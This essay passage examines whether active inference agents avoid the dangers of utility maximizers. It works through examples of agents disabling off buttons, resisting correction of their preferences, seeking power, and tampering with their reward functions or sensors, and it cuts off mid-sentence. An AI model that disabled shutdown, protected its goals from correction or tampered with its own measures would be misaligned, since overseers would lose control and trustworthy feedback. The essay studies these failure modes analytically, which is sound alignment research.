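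The rest of the preferred distribution is a better source of restraint. Suppose the agent with the sharp preference also has an independent preference, with a probability of 0.9, for using no more than one warehouse. A plan certain to need a second warehouse adds about 2.2 to the divergence, compared with a plan certain not to. Raising the probability of getting the paperclips from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the divergence by only 0.076, so the agent uses one warehouse. A maximizer with the matching utilities would do the same, because the second warehouse would lower its expected utility by 2.2 and the extra certainty would raise it by 0.12.

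So the agent's restraint depends on somebody having thought of warehouses. In his interview, Friston gives an example of what happens otherwise. He imagines an office that responds to too much sunlight, or to the wrong amount of carbon dioxide, by locking everybody inside. This stabilizer is dangerous because it keeps its own variables in range at the expense of what Friston calls the other constraints that define goodness.

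The same goes for the caution that Da Costa and colleagues describe. They call the divergence term "mode-seeking", because a plan that misses some acceptable outcomes is penalized much less than one that risks an unwanted outcome. If the designer gave injuries to bystanders a very low preferred probability, the agent will go to some trouble to avoid them. If the designer gave a very low preferred probability to a shortage of paperclips, the agent will be just as cautious about shortages, and would build spare factories and post guards to prevent them.

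### Safeguards and successors

Bostrom's footnote about the 32 paperclips can serve as a test, though it wasn't a reply to active inference. In the footnote, a second count raises the machine's confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose that the count and any repairs raised the actual chance of success by the same amount. The agent with the 0.99 preference would leave the paperclips alone, because its divergence would rise from 0.007 to 0.009. The agent with the sharp preference would count again, because its divergence would fall from 0.0059 to 0.0004. Active inference therefore has an answer to Bostrom, but only for agents that tolerate a fair amount of failure.

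Even the tolerant agent has to do more if the number of paperclips must stay right for a long time. Suppose nothing that goes wrong can be repaired, and the agent wants a 0.99 chance that the number will still be right in a hundred years. The risk in any one year can then be no more than about one in 10,000, so the agent has to consider fires, floods, thieves and people trying to reclaim their steel. A modest target can therefore take a lot of defending, and how much depends on the surroundings as much as on the target.

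Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a different problem in a 2011 LessWrong post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. For instance, if its threshold is an expected total of nine paperclips, it can stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten. Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to change itself can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximizer with the same goal. A maximizer would do at least as well by that goal, and a satisficer doesn't reject plans for exceeding its threshold.

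An agent that minimizes divergence is penalized for doing too well, so Armstrong's argument doesn't carry over directly. But judging by the table, this protection seems weak. For the agent with the 0.99 preference, the divergence from doing too well is at most 0.010, reached when success is certain. If the best it can manage on its own is a 0.95 chance of success, its divergence is 0.041, so it would rather hand the job to a maximizer that is certain to succeed, unless its preferred distribution also covers what else the maximizer might do. An agent that could manage 0.99 by itself would not have this reason to hand over the job.

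Kiefer gives a further example, which is notable because he is on the active inference side. He argues that a powerful system trained to predict the next piece of text, image or sound, and able to take its own earlier outputs into account, could in theory learn to commandeer resources so that it received only easily predicted inputs. In a footnote he remarks drily that in polite circles this is called "active inference". The system's objective is bounded because prediction error can't fall below zero, but that doesn't limit the resources it might use to get close to zero and stay there.

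Kiefer, who coined the phrase "paperclip stabilizer", has another reason for not offering it as a solution. He thinks the form of the objective isn't the root of the problem, so he calls his whole discussion of homeostatic objectives a digression. A program running on a digital computer has a fixed layer of code that determines what its objective means in practice, and the program has no motive of its own to revise that layer. Living things can change even their own set points, for instance by changing their habits. He argues that real motivation requires hardware whose physical fluctuations are part of the agent's thinking, and ordinary computers are designed to suppress those fluctuations. His position is contentious, but if he is right, a paperclip stabilizer in software is no closer to caring about people than a paperclip maximizer is.

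### What a principle about everything can forbid

The remaining, stronger readings of Friston's remark are that the free energy principle itself rules out the paperclip maximizer or at least dooms it. The most useful objection to these readings comes from Steven Byrnes's LessWrong post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). The post is about the brain and appeared about two months before the podcast, so it isn't a reply to Friston on paperclips.

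Byrnes calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that its proponents, including Friston, agree. Every proven theorem is a tautology in the same sense, so he doesn't mean this as an insult. But a theorem's conclusions can't go beyond its premises, and the premise here is roughly that a thing has homeostasis and keeps its body intact. If someone claims the principle implies that organisms do X, Byrnes suggests trying to imagine a very simple thing that has homeostasis and an intact body but doesn't do X. If such a thing is imaginable, the claim is wrong.

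Friston's claim fails because a system can maintain homeostasis while it expands. Suppose a factory has thick walls, a steady internal temperature and robots that repair whatever breaks. It sends out diggers for ore, makes as many paperclips as it can, and builds a second factory whenever it has the parts. The principle applies to this factory because it keeps itself within narrow limits, but those limits protect only the factory, not the people who live on top of the ore. Humans also maintain homeostasis while expanding. They keep their bodies at about 37 degrees and have turned a large share of the planet's land into fields and pasture.

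In the comments under the post, Byrnes makes the same point with a comparison from physics. Hamiltonian mechanics, a general way of writing down the laws of motion, applies to stars, but it would be nonsense to say that stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics. Whether they do depends on facts about stars.

A defender of Friston could answer that each factory may be stable while their spread is not, because it must end when the ore runs out. One commenter on Byrnes's post objects that the principle assumes a steady state, in which the odds of finding a system in any given state stay the same over time. An ever-growing chain of factories has no steady state, so the theorem does not apply to it and therefore does not rule it out. Leventov also reports that Friston and others reformulated the principle in 2022 to cover systems without a steady state, and that version may well cover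 the factories.

An agent this greedy might also be unable to last, but it could still harm people before it failed. Kiefer examines a similar hope, that single-minded optimization would limit itself because it would eventually destroy the machine doing it. He observes that this can affect the machine's choices only if the machine expects its own destruction and treats it as a very bad outcome.

In a reply to Byrnes posted on 3 March 2023, Leventov defends active inference by distinguishing it from the free energy principle. The principle concerns only a system's beliefs about the present. Active inference also assumes that the agent has beliefs about the future and chooses actions that minimize expected free energy with respect to them. In Leventov's view, active inference is "merely inspired by" the principle and can't be derived from it, and he agrees that much of the literature obscures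 this gap. It follows that active inference isn't a tautology, and that its claims about agents might be false.

This is a reasonable answer to Byrnes, but it removes the support for Friston's remark. Leventov writes that the free energy principle isn't meant to explain where an agent's preferences come from. If so, the principle can't exclude a preference for paperclips. It is also unclear how much active inference excludes on Leventov's account. Byrnes asked him for an example of something that has homeostasis but isn't an active inference agent, and pointed out that Leventov had already counted a room with a thermostat and a heater as such an agent.

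Leventov also cites an experiment as a sign that real tissue makes the step from the principle to active inference. In DishBrain (2022), Brett Kagan and colleagues connected neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong and gave them unpredictable electrical stimulation when they missed the ball and regular stimulation when they hit it. They reported apparent learning within five minutes. In the forum discussion, one reader found from the charts that the neurons hit the ball only about once per rally on average, with a paddle that seemed to take up almost half the screen. Byrnes suspected cherry-picking, and Leventov said that he had only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract. Even if the learning was real, it would show only that neurons rearrange themselves to avoid unpredictable input, which an agent could do while wanting almost anything.

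Leventov's best argument for the principle is that nobody knows what design the first very capable AI will have, so a theory that fits every design is useful. That generality may make the principle a good language for discussing alignment, though not a way to tell safe designs from dangerous ones.

### Who sets the preferences

Animals' preferences evolved in ancestors that had to survive among other living things. A machine has no such history, so somebody has to give it preferences or a process that produces them.

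Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an active inference agent's behaviour depends only on its generative model, so the whole problem is choosing the right model, which they call an open problem. As evidence that the approach can work in practice, they cite AXIOM, an active inference system that learns to play arcade games within 10,000 steps. An arcade score has no healthy middle value, so anyone who wants such a system to play well has to give it preferences that favour higher scores. The same will be true of a system meant to earn money.

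They propose letting the machine learn people's preferences. On their account, a person's model of the world describes how things should go from that person's point of view, and the person's well-being is the log evidence for that model. The machine would infer the model from what the person does and then act to fulfil it. They acknowledge several difficulties. A rock at rest may conform perfectly to someone's expectations without helping them. Understanding others doesn't make an agent kind, since a competitor could use the same understanding to manipulate them. Even a benevolent machine might deceive people for their own good. Agents that could do all this don't exist yet.

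A commenter under Byrnes's post, who is probably Jeff Beck, since another comment credits Beck with the same argument, offers a more concrete recipe. He starts from a standard fear about reward maximizers, that a machine told to end world hunger would kill all the humans. To avoid this, he would replace the reward with a distribution over both actions and outcomes:

1. Observe how people make decisions in some area, and record how often they take each action and what results.
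2. Train an agent to reproduce this distribution, so that on average it decides as people do.
3. Shift the outcomes a little towards what we want, keep the distribution of actions the same, and train a second agent on the result.
4. Repeat in small steps, since some outcomes may be out of reach.

The third step lets the agent try to reduce hunger, but only by doing the kinds of things that people already do, about as often as they do them. This explains why a drastic action would score badly, which the claim about self-evidencing alone does not. Such an action has a low probability in the record of human behaviour. The commenter himself says the recipe isn't guaranteed to work.

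Byrnes likes the general aim but doubts that anyone could collect the data. Most human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible. Others are hard to interpret because an observer can't easily tell a deliberate movement from a jostle. The data also wouldn't include the outcomes people want from advanced AI, such as a gadget nobody has invented. An agent that keeps strictly to human patterns of action is safe in roughly the way a human employee is, and it may be about as productive. The people who paid for the system would push to loosen the restriction.

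None of these proposals refutes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An active inference agent's intelligence is mostly its ability to model and predict the world, and its goal is set by its preferred distribution. A designer can improve the predictions without changing the preferences. An agent whose preferred distribution peaks at 10²⁸ paperclips would still be a stabilizer, but at one gram per paperclip it would need more matter than the Earth contains.

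The best case against orthogonality would be that intelligence and goals can't be separated so neatly, because active inference treats goals as a kind of belief. Da Costa and colleagues allow an agent's preferences to change with what it observes. Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to mix goals with beliefs, since an agent can obviously want something without expecting it, or expect something without wanting it. But even if learning does shape an agent's goals, it would shape them towards whatever the agent encounters, so an agent raised in a paperclip factory could come to prefer paperclips. Kiefer suggests, as a philosophical possibility, that openness to change might contain the beginnings of moral agency, but he has in mind agents built on his special hardware.

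A system may also fail to hold a target it has been given. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose tested language models on long-running text tasks modelled on biology and economics. In some tasks the model had to keep a quantity near a set point, and in others it had to look after several quantities at once. The models seemed to understand the tasks and often did well for a while, but some then began to push a single quantity up without limit, ignoring the target, and usually didn't recover. Other runs went well to the end. The tests show that a system can have a bounded goal in its instructions and still act for long stretches as if the goal were unbounded. Because the models weren't active inference agents, the results don't establish how one would behave.

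## Whether self-evidencing builds in self-preservation

Omohundro's chess robot values survival only as a means to playing chess, but survival seems to matter more directly to a self-evidencing agent. If the agent's model of itself describes a working machine, it has to keep working to confirm that model. Friston dismissed the paperclip maximizer on the grounds that things that last keep returning to their characteristic states. But that same tendency, which critics of the utility maximizer find reassuring, may lead an agent to prevent people from switching it off.

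Roman Leventov linked active inference to self-preservation in a 2022 LessWrong post. He points out that the theory doesn't specify how far ahead an agent should look when it ranks plans by their expected free energy. Leventov thinks the natural choice is the agent's whole lifetime, which for a machine may have no end. The total over an endless period is infinite, so the agent can't minimize it, but it can still do better by learning to plan accurately further ahead and to carry out its plans. Since nearly any capable agent would want these abilities, Leventov concludes that we can equate instrumental convergence with minimizing expected free energy.

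Leventov also saw a danger in this, because an AI might believe that it is the kind of agent that minimizes free energy and put this belief ahead of whatever its designers had added to keep it aligned. Even if the designers left the belief out, the AI could acquire it by reading the active inference literature. He was unsure whether advanced AI had to be an active inference agent.

The word "equate" seems too strong. Instrumental convergence is a claim about means that serve many different goals, whereas expected free energy already contains the agent's goals, in the preferred distribution. The means an agent needs still depend on those goals and on how far ahead it plans. An agent designed to plan one hour ahead has little use for skill at planning decades ahead. Most of Leventov's examples of preferences are biological ones that help keep animals alive, but a machine's preferences may have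 nothing to do with its survival.

Leventov made the bolder claim, in a separate forum discussion, that active inference agents are reflectively stable by construction. An agent is reflectively stable if it would choose to stay as it is even when it could rewrite itself. His reasoning was that active inference agents want to be themselves for as long as possible, and if they redefine themselves, they then want to be their redefined selves. He allowed one exception, an agent that no longer wants to exist.

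This is a weak kind of stability, because an agent that wants to be whatever it currently is would approve of itself after any change, so it might drift a long way from the goals people gave it. If "being itself" includes keeping its present preferences, the agent is more stable, but it also has a reason to resist people who want to correct those preferences. Either way, Leventov's claim should worry people who hope that self-evidencing makes machines safe, though how much depends on whether a self-evidencing agent has to prefer to keep running.

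### The off button

Suppose people will press a machine's off button with a probability of 0.1. If the machine disables the button, a power cut will still stop it with a probability of 0.001. A stopped machine observes nothing, so its preferred distribution has to be over the machine's state, as in Da Costa and colleagues' version of the theory. We set the ambiguity term to zero. The table gives the divergence for two agents, one whose preferred probability of running is 0.999 and one whose preferred probability is 0.9.

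| Preferred probability of running | Leave the button alone | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.367 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.100 |

The first entry is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) = 0.367. The second term dominates because the agent faces a 10% chance of an outcome it wants only once in a thousand times.

The first agent disables the button and the second leaves it alone, although they use the same formula and differ only in their preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) treats the preferred distribution as determining an agent's goal, which doesn't require the goal to include continuing to run.

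The formula does make some difference. A maximizer with the utility ln P would disable the button even with the 0.9 preference, because doing so would raise its expected utility from −0.325 to −0.108. The active inference agent tolerates the button for the same reason that the agent with the 0.99 preference tolerated some failure with its paperclips.

But the second agent disables the button too if the chance that people will press it rises above about 26%. People are most likely to press it when the machine is behaving badly, so the agent would disable the button when they most need it. And if people never pressed it, the agent would have a reason to switch itself off one time in ten.

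An agent can have a reason to preserve itself even if its preferences don't include survival. Suppose a heating controller's only preference is for the room to be warm with a probability of 0.99. The room is warm 99% of the time while the controller runs and 30% of the time if someone has switched it off. If the controller leaves its off button alone, there is a 10% chance that someone will press it, so the chance of a warm room is 0.921 and the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes is 0.097 nats. If it disables the button, the divergence is almost zero, because the controller keeps running and heating the room.

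A designer could instead include the button in the agent's preferences. Suppose the preferred distribution gives 0.9 to running with no press, 0.099 to stopping after a press, and 0.001 to running on after a press. If people will press the button with a probability of 0.1 whatever the agent does, leaving the wire intact gives a divergence of 0.001 and cutting it gives 0.461, so the agent leaves it intact. But if people will press the button half the time, the divergence is 0.516 even with the wire intact, and the agent could lower it by talking them out of some presses. If they hardly ever pressed the button, the agent could lower the divergence by provoking more presses.

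Alignment theorists have found the same difficulty in other kinds of agent. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they have to give something up to do so. The example above suggests that replacing expected utility with divergence doesn't remove the problem.

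A utility maximizer doesn't have to seek its own survival, either. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, as a precaution against dangerous abilities such as escaping from a restricted test environment. Such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein thinks this risk is less serious than it sounds. Under both formalisms, then, whether an agent resists shutdown depends mainly on its goals and on whether it must keep running to achieve them.

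### What the power-seeking theorems cover

Most goals might still give an agent a reason to stay switched on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a claim of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, receives a reward for each state it visits, and acts optimally for its reward function. They define the power of a state as the reward the agent can get from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions.

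Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, since the agent can't leave it and has to take whatever reward it gives. A room with two spots where the agent can stay has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the better of two random draws.

To define "most" in their result, they take a reward function, swap its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a simple example from the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a piece of fruit gets it in the other four, so most of the six favour staying alive. Turner and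 colleagues prove more generally that agents maximizing their average reward over an unlimited future tend to avoid a shutdown state, because it is only one of many states they could end up in.

They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet understand when power-seeking, as they define it, would disempower anyone.

Their theorems don't apply directly to an agent that minimizes divergence, because they assume that a plan's value is the sum of each state's reward times how often the agent visits it, with later visits counting for less. Divergence depends on the whole distribution, so no fixed list of rewards can reproduce it. The theorems do apply when preferences are very sharp and the agent plans well enough, because active inference then becomes reward maximization.

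Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to agents that don't maximize anything. They require only that the decision rule be "retargetable", which roughly means that whenever the rule favours shutdown, swapping entries in its settings can make it favour something else. They don't discuss active inference, but a simple case fits their definition. Suppose an agent's preferred distribution gives 0.7 to death, 0.2 to the cherry and 0.1 to the apple. If it has to pick one outcome, it picks death, which has the lowest divergence. If it can randomize, it dies 70% of the time. There are again six ways to assign the three probabilities, and in four of them the agent is more likely to live than to die. This assumes that the ambiguity term is the same for every outcome. Swapping the preferences doesn't change how ambiguous each outcome is, so large differences in ambiguity could change the count.

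The theorems therefore seem to offer active inference no general exemption. The harder question is what they establish about any agent.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks they establish much less than the argument for AI risk needs. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, keeps the same distinction:

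- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The same point applies to the off-button example. Suppose the agent with the 0.999 preference for running also has an independent 0.99 preference for leaving its controls alone. A plan certain to disable the button then adds about 4.6 to the divergence and removes only 0.367, so the agent leaves the button alone.

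Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions as if designers had no say in which one a machine gets. If someone shuffled the values a decent person assigns to helping an old lady, mugging her, insulting her and murdering her, most of the results would favor something other than helping her. That is no reason to expect a decent person to mug her. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that this difficulty needs an argument, which the theorems don't supply.

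He develops the point with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. A defender can reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, but that gives up the counting argument. If the defender instead accepts that most agents would go to Dreamland, then people can deal with the threat by telling machines about it.

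Dreamland shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. This choice matters even more in active inference. A utility maximizer that gives every state the same utility is indifferent to being stopped. An active inference designer with no view about shutdown might likewise spread the preferred distribution evenly over 1,000 states, only one of which is "stopped". This unintentionally gives "running" a probability of 0.999, and an agent that can spread its time evenly over the other 999 states will disable the button, as in the first row of the table. If the designer had listed only "running" and "stopped", the agent would prefer to spend half its time stopped.

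Thorstad seems right that the theorems don't show that catastrophe is likely. But the heating controller example doesn't depend on a count of possible goals. The controller can do its job only while it is running, so it has a reason to disable its button and will do so unless another preference outweighs that reason.

### Selves that can change

Kiefer accepts that an agent built to keep its variables near their targets could come to "want" to avoid death, since dying would take it through states far outside its normal range. He doesn't think this is the essence of agency. In his account, a general tendency to increase entropy drives living things, and he reads this tendency as openness to variation and change. Each organism's body and habits constrain the tendency, and the organism protects its particular form only contingently. He calls selfishness a "learned behavior" of life and says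 that clinging to one local structure no matter what is characteristic of cancer.

If Kiefer is right, self-evidencing doesn't have to mean protecting a narrow self, because an agent could let its present form go without acting against what drives it. But this does little to settle whether such an agent would be safe. Kiefer uses fire as a pure illustration of life in his sense, and fire is dangerous to people even though it doesn't try to preserve its present form. He also admits that plankton are "deeply aligned" with human beings on his account, and that agreement about particular values needs much more. His argument concerns agents whose hardware fluctuations are part of their thinking, so it offers no reassurance about active inference software on an ordinary computer.

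A more technical reply concerns machines that rewrite themselves. In a self-published paper of 2026, Buteau, in *The Explosion Afraid of Itself*, argues that active inference agents have a built-in brake on self-modification. He assumes that the agent is aligned at the start, and doesn't try to explain how to make it so. The agent scores a change to itself as it would any other plan, by its expected free energy, and Buteau finds two costs:

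- If the change affects how the agent perceives, it can't be sure what its successor would observe. Buteau counts this uncertainty as ambiguity, and argues that for small changes it grows at least with the square of the size of the change.
- If the change affects what the agent does, it foresees outcomes further from its present preferences, which raises the divergence.

The first penalty grows with each further change in the same direction, because the original agent has to predict successors that are less and less like itself. If the steps are equal and the bound for the first is 1 unit, it is 4 for the second and 100 for the tenth, and the ten add up to 385. In Buteau's tests on toy agents with 3 to 12 hidden states, this penalty grew with roughly the square of the change. He measured only the penalties an agent would foresee, and leaves open whether an agent choosing between successors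 would avoid those with high penalties.

The first penalty probably does not belong in the score. Buteau treats the agent's own future model as part of the hidden state, and the ambiguity term covers only the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. Uncertainty about the successor should therefore fall outside that term. If later observations would resolve that uncertainty, it should count as expected information gain, which lowers the score, so a curious agent might find an unfamiliar successor attractive.

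The second cost is sounder, but it closely resembles a danger that Omohundro and Bostrom described, that a capable agent would protect its present goals. Suppose an agent prefers outcome A 90% of the time, and people want to change this to 50%. A successor that brings about A half the time has a divergence of 0.511 from the agent's present preferences, while the agent now has 0. The number is the same whether A is good or terrible for people. Buteau acknowledges this. The cost applies to change in every direction, including towards better alignment, so a misaligned agent has to be corrected from outside its own objective.

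This restraint is also weaker for what Buteau calls a desperate agent, one that expects to miss its preferences badly whatever it does. In his simulations, the reduction in divergence that such agents could foresee from modifying themselves was 100 to 400 times larger than for other agents. He thinks an aligned agent should behave this way, because it would face the same crisis as the people it serves. But an agent that strongly prefers to keep running and expects people to switch it off would also be desperate in this sense.

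## Whether such an agent would tamper with its own reward or senses

A machine that can rewrite itself can also rewrite whatever measures how well it is doing. This is one kind of reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Kiefer gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward when its sensors register no mess. The robot can earn that reward by cleaning, but also by not looking at messy rooms or by switching off its camera.

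Kiefer uses "wireheading" for agents that modify their own sensors and "reward tampering" for agents that modify the function that computes the reward. "Wireheading" recalls experiments in which rats that could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre forgot to eat and sleep. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use "reward tampering" for both kinds of interference and "wireheading" for interference with the function. It is clearer to call interference with what the reward function receives "input tampering" and interference with the function itself "function tampering".

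Kiefer begins with human addiction. Taking a drug for pleasure makes sense as a short-sighted way to get reward, but we regard addiction in people as a disorder. He is unsettled that a pure reward maximizer has "no possible grounds for diverging from this course of action". A capable, well-informed maximizer should raise its reward through any channel it can find, and it will find more channels the better it understands the world and itself.

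Kiefer then considers whether the fault lies in the simplicity of the objective. Babies also manipulate their surroundings to satisfy simple wants, and they grow out of it. A homeostatic objective might be less open to abuse, especially if no single number represents it. In predictive coding, for example, each node in a network reduces its local error, and the objective is implicit in these corrections. He thinks such an objective should be "at least marginally harder" to hack than a single score.

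But this doesn't solve what Kiefer sees as the deeper problem, which is that a fixed layer of code determines what the objective means in practice. An agent might work out how to change that code, which he calls controller hacking, but its current objective gives it no reason to. Spreading the objective over many nodes doesn't change this, because fixed code still governs every node.

Kiefer therefore expects the agent to change its reward but not its controller. This is consistent if the fixed part of the program is an instruction to maximize a certain number, since the agent then has a reason to edit the number but not the instruction. However, a designer can give the agent a different fixed instruction.

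### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the alternatives with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds there and no rocks. One floor tile holds the reward for each diamond, and another holds the reward for each rock. When the agent steps on either tile, that tile's value flips between +1 and −1. At the start, the reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the values.

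| Agent | How it judges a plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the reward it will receive, whatever function computes it by then | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, allowing for changes | By its present function, knowing that its later self will follow any new one | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | By its present function, as if its later self would follow it too | Passes the user, who corrects it, and collects diamonds |

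The standard agent behaves as Kiefer expects. The agent that allows for changes doesn't tamper, but it avoids correction to protect its goals, as Omohundro argued. The agent that ignores changes has no incentive to tamper with its reward function or to protect it. Everitt and colleagues prove this assuming that the function doesn't affect the world directly and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. Such an agent won't guard its function against accidents, which may be a disadvantage.

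Kiefer's claim that a reward maximizer has no possible grounds for refraining from tampering is too strong. It is true of an agent that maximizes the reward it will receive, but an agent that uses its present reward function to judge the future it predicts has grounds to refrain.

An active inference agent with a fixed preferred distribution is closer to the second kind. It scores its forecasts against the preferences it has now, so a plan doesn't score better by replacing those preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy. This protects against function tampering but not input tampering. Spreading the objective over many local errors gives little protection against input tampering either, because the agent can reduce all the errors at once by finding the right surroundings, without editing each one.

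### The dark room

Critics of active inference have asked for years why people and animals, if they act to avoid surprise, don't find a dark, silent, empty room and stay there. Such a room is about as predictable as surroundings get. This objection is known as the dark room problem.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the dark-room problem in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The standard answer is that surprise depends on the agent's model. People expect light, food and company, so a dark room is very surprising to them even when little happens in it. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* expresses this as a difference between how unpredictable the agent's states are in themselves and how surprising they are under its particular model.

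Suppose an agent's model assigns a probability of 0.99 to light and 0.01 to darkness. In a dark room, its observations never vary, so their entropy is zero, but each one has a surprise of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. In surroundings that are light 99% of the time, the entropy and average surprise are both about 0.056. The dark room is therefore better if the agent minimizes entropy, but far worse if it minimizes surprise under its model. A different animal could have a different model, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might well expect a dark room.

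Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), accept that this gives the agent a reason to leave, but doubt that it explains much. They compare it with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that such an explanation fits any behaviour. Similarly, one could say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still.

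Critics also ask why an agent should act on a prediction instead of dropping it. A thirsty agent that predicts it will drink can find water, or it can start predicting that it won't drink, which is easier. Making such predictions impossible to revise wouldn't explain how people fast or go on hunger strike, and adding exceptions for those cases would turn the predictions into a description of whatever people do. Hunger doesn't force the agent out of a dark room. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that his hunger there would be easy to predict because it would grow until he died.

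Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that goals are predictions held with high precision, or roughly, high confidence. Some of these, such as predictions about the state of the body, are innate, and others gain precision through habit or from parents and peers. They have no fixed ranking, so presumably a hunger striker's cause can outweigh the prediction of a meal. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent which reduces its errors over the long term will be curious enough to leave the dark room. But Sun and Firestone had already noted that people also read poetry and ride rollercoasters, and it is hard to explain all of this as a way to make better predictions later.

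The charge of triviality matters less for machines than for people. A psychologist who infers someone's preferred distribution from their behavior can explain any behavior afterwards, but when an engineer specifies the distribution in advance, tests can contradict the predictions that follow from it. The agent then stays out of the dark room because the engineer gave it the right preferences, which a theory of surprise can't supply. If the engineer gets them wrong, the agent may look for a dark room or build one, which is the danger in Kiefer's earlier example of a predictor that seizes resources to keep its inputs easy to predict.

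### The reading and the room

A heating agent, for example, could either run its heater or hold its thermometer against a lamp. Running the heater would make the room warm with probability 0.9, and the thermometer would report the room's temperature correctly. Using the lamp would make the thermometer read "warm" for certain, but the unheated room would be warm with probability only 0.2. The table gives the expected free energy of each plan for an agent that prefers a warm reading with probability 0.99 and for one that prefers a warm room with the same probability.

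| Plan | Chance of a warm reading | Chance of a warm room | Score, preference about the reading | Score, preference about the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the heater | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Hold the thermometer to the lamp | 1 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 3.186 |

Lower scores are better, so the first agent uses the lamp and the second runs the heater. The ambiguity term doesn't stop the first agent because it penalizes random readings, like those of the broken thermometer in the earlier example. A thermometer that always reads "warm" isn't random, so its ambiguity is zero, even though it reveals nothing about the room. The agent gives up some expected information by using the lamp, but in this case the better match with its preferences outweighs that loss.

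Da Costa and colleagues define preferences over external states in their alignment paper too, so their agent belongs in the last column. The second agent can still tamper with its thermometer if its model is wrong. Suppose the model does not include lamps and assumes that the thermometer always shows the room's temperature. After a few trials, the agent will conclude that holding the thermometer to the lamp warms the room, and it will do this to warm the room, just as it would otherwise have used the heater.

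Everitt and colleagues reach a similar solution in reinforcement learning. In another version of their grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can also add fake diamonds to its view, which they compare to taping little pictures onto its camera lens. The standard agent covers its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. They propose computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, an idea that goes back to the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. The agent sees the real diamonds before it tampers with its view and can later remove the fake ones, so tracking the real diamonds helps a model predict the agent's future observations.

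This works under two conditions. First, the agent's observations must sometimes show whether it has done the task, because otherwise its beliefs can't represent success. Second, the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly. If one model encodes "90% sure of a diamond" as (0.9, 0.1) and its replacement encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function will reward the opposite behaviour. The same conditions apply to an active inference agent whose designer specifies preferences over hidden states, particularly if the agent learns for itself what those states are.

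Kulveit is less worried about tampering, at least in people. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, he describes an agent that picks up a cup because it strongly predicts it will soon be holding one. Filan asks why it wouldn't look at a picture of its hand holding the cup instead. Kulveit answers that a still picture wouldn't fit the agent's model of the world, and that pictures good enough to fool it are rare. He also mentions the rubber hand illusion, in which people start to treat a fake hand as their own when an experimenter strokes it in time with their real one. If such illusions were easy to create, he says, people might fall into wireheading traps more often. A capable machine could probably create them for itself, so his argument offers little reassurance about AI.

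### Wishful thinking

An agent can also make its beliefs match its preferences without changing the world or its sensors. Kulveit thinks active inference predicts some of this by default, because the brain has trouble separating what it hopes for from what it expects. Someone who hopes to meet a friend, for example, may mistake strangers for that friend. Kulveit suggests that this one limitation could explain many of the biases psychologists have catalogued.

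The heating agent shows how serious the problem could be for a machine. Suppose its thermometer is right 90% of the time and reads "cold". If the agent starts with no opinion about the room, Bayes' rule gives a 10% chance that the room is warm. If it uses its preferred distribution as its starting belief, the chance is

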